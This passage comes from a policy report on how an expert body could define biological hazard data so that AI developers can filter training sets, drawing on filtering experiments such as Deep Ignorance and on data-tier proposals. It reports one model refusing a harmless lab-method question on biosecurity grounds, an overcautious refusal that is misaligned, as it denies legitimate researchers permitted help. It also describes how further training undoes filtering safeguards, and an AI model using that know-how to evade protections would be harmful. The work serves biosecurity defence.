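Some of these scores are debatable. The Forum's low score for legitimacy reflects how well governments and the public would accept it, but AI developers may care more about the quality of its advice. A guideline from the evaluation group could become common practice among developers without any government's approval, particularly if SecureBio and its Chinese counterparts both adopted it. The high scores for the ICAO-style agency and the IPCC-style body are generous because they assume that China and the United States would join. If either stayed out, the agency would have a mandate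 from most of the world but little influence over many of the models it was meant to assess.

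## What a usable hazard definition would contain

Developers can use a hazard definition only if two engineers at different companies would apply it to the same documents and get nearly the same result. A rule such as "Models should not hold knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon" is too vague to meet this standard.

An expert body would therefore have to settle several points that scientific reports usually leave open. The definition should specify which models and users it covers, since a verified vaccine researcher needs answers that an anonymous user doesn't. It should include many examples labeled as harmful or harmless, especially borderline ones, and state how many harmless documents a developer may lose to catch one more harmful one. It also needs a version number and a review date, or a company and its regulator could argue about different versions. Experts can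 do most of this work, but governments would have to set, or at least approve, the acceptable loss of harmless material.

### Purpose and content

The BWC bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, and it has no list of forbidden organisms. A vaccine laboratory can therefore legally hold a small sample of a dangerous virus that would be illegal in a weapons programme. The treaty would also cover a new virus designed by an AI model without needing an amendment.

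A training filter can't apply a definition like that. It processes a document months before anyone asks the model a question, and no one can tell from a paper about how a virus spreads whether it will help a vaccine designer or an attacker. The people who build the filter have to judge the content by how much it would help each kind of user. They can delete material that would help hostile users a lot and peaceful users only a little, with little loss. Material that would help both a lot is much harder to deal with, and it may be better to keep it and control who gets access.

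Safeguards applied later can take some account of purpose, because a company can look at a whole conversation or check a user's identity, but they still rely heavily on content. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports the answers of six models to a question about a laboratory method that helps find infections in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the other five, including Opus 5, also from Anthropic, answered. This was only one question, but anyone judging it by its purpose would have allowed it.

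### Four forms of definition

The table compares four forms that a definition could take. The rates of ageing are rough judgements.

| Form | What it catches | What it misses | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of organisms | Text about known pathogens, and their sequences | General techniques, and organisms nobody has listed | Slowly for natural organisms, immediately for designed ones |
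| Threshold on what a model can help a user do | Dangerous combinations of knowledge, advice and tools | Which data gave the model the ability | The wording lasts for years, the measurements for months |
| Tiers of data with access rules | New data likely to give a model a dangerous ability | Data that is already public, and abilities learned from unexpected data | Probably within a year or two |
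| Shared test | What a finished model actually does | Anything nobody wrote a question about | Within months |

#### A list of organisms

Lists of pathogens are easy to understand, and searching text for the names takes very little computing power. But such a search would also flag a newspaper article about an outbreak, and it could miss a paper on a risky general technique that names no pathogen.

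A list also makes it hard to tell whether a filter has worked. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* sorts viral proteins into nested sets, from all viruses down to a short list of pathogens of concern. Removing all viral proteins from the training data reduced the models' basic ability to predict protein sequences, but mostly for viruses that infect people and aren't on the list. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the decline. A developer who saw only the average decline could easily assume that the filter had worked equally well for the listed pathogens.

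#### A threshold on what a model can help a user do

AI companies already use thresholds. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying weapons of mass destruction. INHR also wants governments to base safety standards on capabilities, and to test AI models together with the robots and other tools they work with. That would catch dangers that no single document or model contains.

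A threshold gives a developer a goal but no method for reaching it. A developer whose model crosses it still has to work out which of several hundred million documents were responsible. "Significantly" is also vague, and its meaning can change over time. If each model is compared with what people could already do using last year's models, every new one may look only slightly more dangerous, even as the total risk rises a great deal. The body should use a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do without AI.

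#### Tiers of data with access rules

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five "biosecurity data levels". They sort data by the abilities it would probably give an AI model that trained on it, and match each level with an access rule. In general terms, the levels are:

| Level | Data | Access rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
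| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How certain animal viruses behave | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people behave | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. The proposal covers newly created data and does not restrict data that is already public. In the United States, an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would write precise rules for each level and revise them regularly.

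This is the most developed of the four forms, but an engineer couldn't use it yet. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules for asking scientists what results can be "reasonably anticipated", then use the same phrase to define their own levels. They leave the board to specify virus families, data types and quantities. They also assume that a model can acquire an ability only from data closely related to it. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if that approach works widely, the levels will need revision.

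Slow approvals are also a risk. American committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, so Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, argues that the levels might have restricted much of the early research data on the new coronavirus. The proposal exempts pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak, though, which answers most of the objection if someone lifts the restrictions within days. But in the first weeks of an outbreak scientists also rely on earlier work on related viruses, which would have been restricted when it was done.

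Developers could sort biological AI tools in the same way. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes risk levels for tools and criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. Yassif of NTI wrote a month later that clearly defined risk tiers were the next task. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects AI agents to get better at reproducing tools from partial descriptions, in which case withholding a tool would protect less.

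Data from laboratory experiments is harder to reproduce than software, so access rules may last longer for data than for tools. RAND's Steph Guerra told Owens that companies already restrict much of their biological data, and that open data and tools, including those from universities, are more of a concern. A rule on new data would therefore most affect academic scientists, who have the least money to comply. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform.

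#### A shared test

A shared test checks what a finished model does, so it can reveal that a filter has failed. In June 2026, GovAI called for a common standard for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse, because developers have not agreed on one.

Tests can be poor measures of what a model knows. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark, covers knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the four possible answers. A developer could therefore appear to fail this test because its model is good at spotting patterns in exam answers.

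Test results also go out of date after a model's release, so SecureBio now repeats its refusal test regularly. A definition that relies on a test should require regular retesting.

No single form of definition is enough. The most practical combination would use a threshold to set the goal, tiers to determine what happens to data, and a test to check the result, with a list of organisms only as a quick first screen.

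### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before training would prevent a language model from learning the subject. They trained several models from scratch that differed only in the filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The researchers borrowed their definition of biological hazard from WMDP-Bio, whose makers supplied 24,453 scientific papers as examples of what to remove and 66,360 general biology papers as examples of what to keep. A language model extracted technical terms from most of the papers in the first group, and the list was then pruned to 6,178 terms. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed roughly 35 million documents, or about 8.4% of the main training collection. The weak filter did the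 same in the main stage of training, but in a shorter final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which put about half back.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Hazard questions, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25% |

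The multiple-choice scores exclude questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining questions, the weak filter removed half of the model's advantage over guessing. When the model had to judge each answer separately, either filter removed nearly all of that advantage. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%. Its effect also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining intended to undo it, more than ten times as many as the safeguards that the team added after training could withstand.

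These are impressive results for such a simple filter, but even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject. The experiment therefore can't show how much the filter would reduce a leading model's knowledge.

#### The cost to ordinary biology

The strong filter lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 percentage points and the weak filter by 0.1. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The effect within biology is less clear, because their two measures of harmless knowledge, one for school and college biology and one for subjects outside biology, both left out virology and medical genetics. They left virology out of the biology measure because it overlaps with the hazard questions. That is reasonable for measuring a filter, but losing virology knowledge would harm vaccine research.

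The filters also deleted harmless documents. On a set of documents with known labels, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even with the classifier, the weak filter deleted a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, and a report on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, and they expect better engineering to reduce these errors.

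Better engineering can't fix a mistake in the definition. The researchers say they didn't try to work out where the boundary should be, and used the WMDP-Bio benchmark as their target. If its makers had chosen different papers, the same method would have produced a different term list and a different model. The full WMDP benchmark, which also covers subjects outside biology, cost more than $200,000 to make, while the computing contract for all the main training runs came to $476,000. An expert body could save every developer the cost of creating a definition, and would probably create a better one.

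#### Later results

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer method that removes short passages from a document and keeps the rest. Models can learn an ability from a few sentences, and deleting whole documents to remove them also discards a lot of harmless text. The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so as a substitute for removing dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. If developers adopt this method, experts will have to mark passages within their examples, which takes much longer than sorting whole papers into two groups.

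The protein study found that filtering the training data of biological AI models mainly affected their predictions about viral proteins. The largest models predicted the effects of mutations much better than the smallest. Filtered models achieved 99% of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones, although the 36% figure is quite uncertain. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason they can safely release a model for anyone to download. That argument is much weaker when modest further training can undo the protection.

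*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training the model against the unwanted subject. Undoing the combination took about 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone, though the total was still small. This experiment also used medicine as a substitute, and its largest model had only about a billion parameters. The best texts for this training may not be the ones a developer should delete, so an expert body might have to supply two sets of examples.

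O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to make filtering less harmful to science. A company could remove dual-use knowledge from its model, keep that knowledge in a separate library, and connect the model to the library only for trusted users. The data levels could then determine what goes into the library and who may use it.

### Details that are too dangerous to publish

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A precise public list of the data that makes AI models dangerous would help developers remove it, but would also show attackers what to look for. Because of this risk, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filter had removed, even though all of them came from public collections.

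The body could split its definition into a public text and a restricted annex. The public text would describe each class of data in general terms, explain the reasoning and summarise the evidence. The annex would contain the exact specifications, the sorted examples and the test questions, and would go only to developers who need them. This would work fairly well for AI companies, since only a few employees have to see the examples behind a filter.

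A confidential annex would work badly for rules on laboratory data. Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to classify their own data before they collect it, and scientists can't follow rules they aren't allowed to read. The access rules would have to be public, and somewhat broader than the annex so that they didn't reveal exactly what is dangerous.

Secrecy also reduces legitimacy. Pakistan's complaint in Geneva about "exported" standards would be much harder to answer if Pakistan couldn't read the standard. The body could let cleared reviewers from many countries check the annex and publish whether they agree with it. But each country issues its own security clearances, and the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept each other's. A trusted research environment might be a better option, because reviewers could run their own checks on the restricted material and take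 away only the results. Governments would then need to agree that one computer system is secure, rather than that every reviewer is trustworthy.

AI companies hold some of the best evidence, because they test their models before release and publish only part of the results. Experts could see the rest under a confidentiality agreement, much as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for building this kind of capacity before a release surprises governments, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos did with its hacking ability. Anthropic itself chose which organisations got early access to Claude Mythos. An expert body should choose its own reviewers, so that a company can't show its tests only to people it expects to agree with it. The body should also reserve the right to publish its conclusions, even if the company can ask it to remove dangerous details.

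### Should the definition cover accidents?

In August 2026, GovAI argued that policymakers concentrate on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents have caused well-documented harm in both legitimate research and weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories with little safety training. These people mean no harm, so screening for bad intentions won't stop them.

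GovAI is right that this is a gap, because a threshold based on whether a model could help a novice make a weapon could miss an enthusiastic student who grows something dangerous by mistake. But the claim that AI will cause more accidents is still mostly a forecast, and GovAI itself says that accidents usually do less damage than the worst kinds of misuse. A definition that included everything that might go wrong in a laboratory would cover much of ordinary biology, and models would refuse harmless questions even more often.

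Refusals can also make accidents more likely. A student who asks how to handle a sample safely should get an answer. A model that refuses, or knows too little about the organism to answer correctly, could leave the student worse off. INHR includes errors and invented answers from AI models in its definition of biosafety for this field. A hazard definition should therefore list safety advice among the things a model should provide.

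Most of GovAI's practical proposals don't need a wider definition. It proposes requiring people to show that they meet biosafety standards before they get access to high-risk models, creating a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, and setting containment standards for automated laboratories, with rules on when an experiment must stop. The biosafety requirement would fit easily into the access rules for the upper data levels. The register would be even more useful to an expert body, because it would show whether AI is causing more accidents and whether the definition should change.

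### From discovery to a changed filter

Suppose a research team suspects that a new class of laboratory data (class X) gives biological AI models a dangerous ability. The times below are estimates for a small expert body that already exists and can share evidence securely.

| Step | What happens | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The team compares models trained with and without class X, and a second team repeats the comparison | 6–10 weeks |
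| Intake | The body receives the results confidentially and chooses reviewers without conflicts of interest | 1–2 weeks |
| Expert review | Biologists and AI researchers assess the danger and the cost to useful research | 6–9 weeks |
| Publication | The body issues a general statement and sends developers a restricted annex | 1–2 weeks |
| New filter | Developers build the filter and check how much harmless data it removes | 2–4 weeks |
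| Filtering | Developers run the new filter over their training data | 1–2 weeks |
| **Total** | | **17–29 weeks** |

The whole process would take about four to seven months. The estimate for expert review comes from the UN panel's first brief, which took about nine weeks. Running the filter is relatively quick. O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 500 million documents in a day and a half on 80 chips, and large developers have more data but also far more chips.

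Even then, only models trained afterwards would benefit, so users might not see a difference for several more months. Developers could act sooner on models already in use. If the body warned them privately at intake, they could tighten refusals and monitoring within days. Such a warning should expire after perhaps 90 days unless the review supports it, because a false alarm could otherwise block harmless research indefinitely.

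The times would be much longer if every government had to approve the text, or if the body had to recruit its reviewers first. They could be shorter if the body already had agreements with laboratories to repeat worrying experiments, since discovery is the longest step in the table. Skipping the repetition would be a mistake, because one team's result might come from an error in its data, and every developer that followed it would remove useful biology needlessly.
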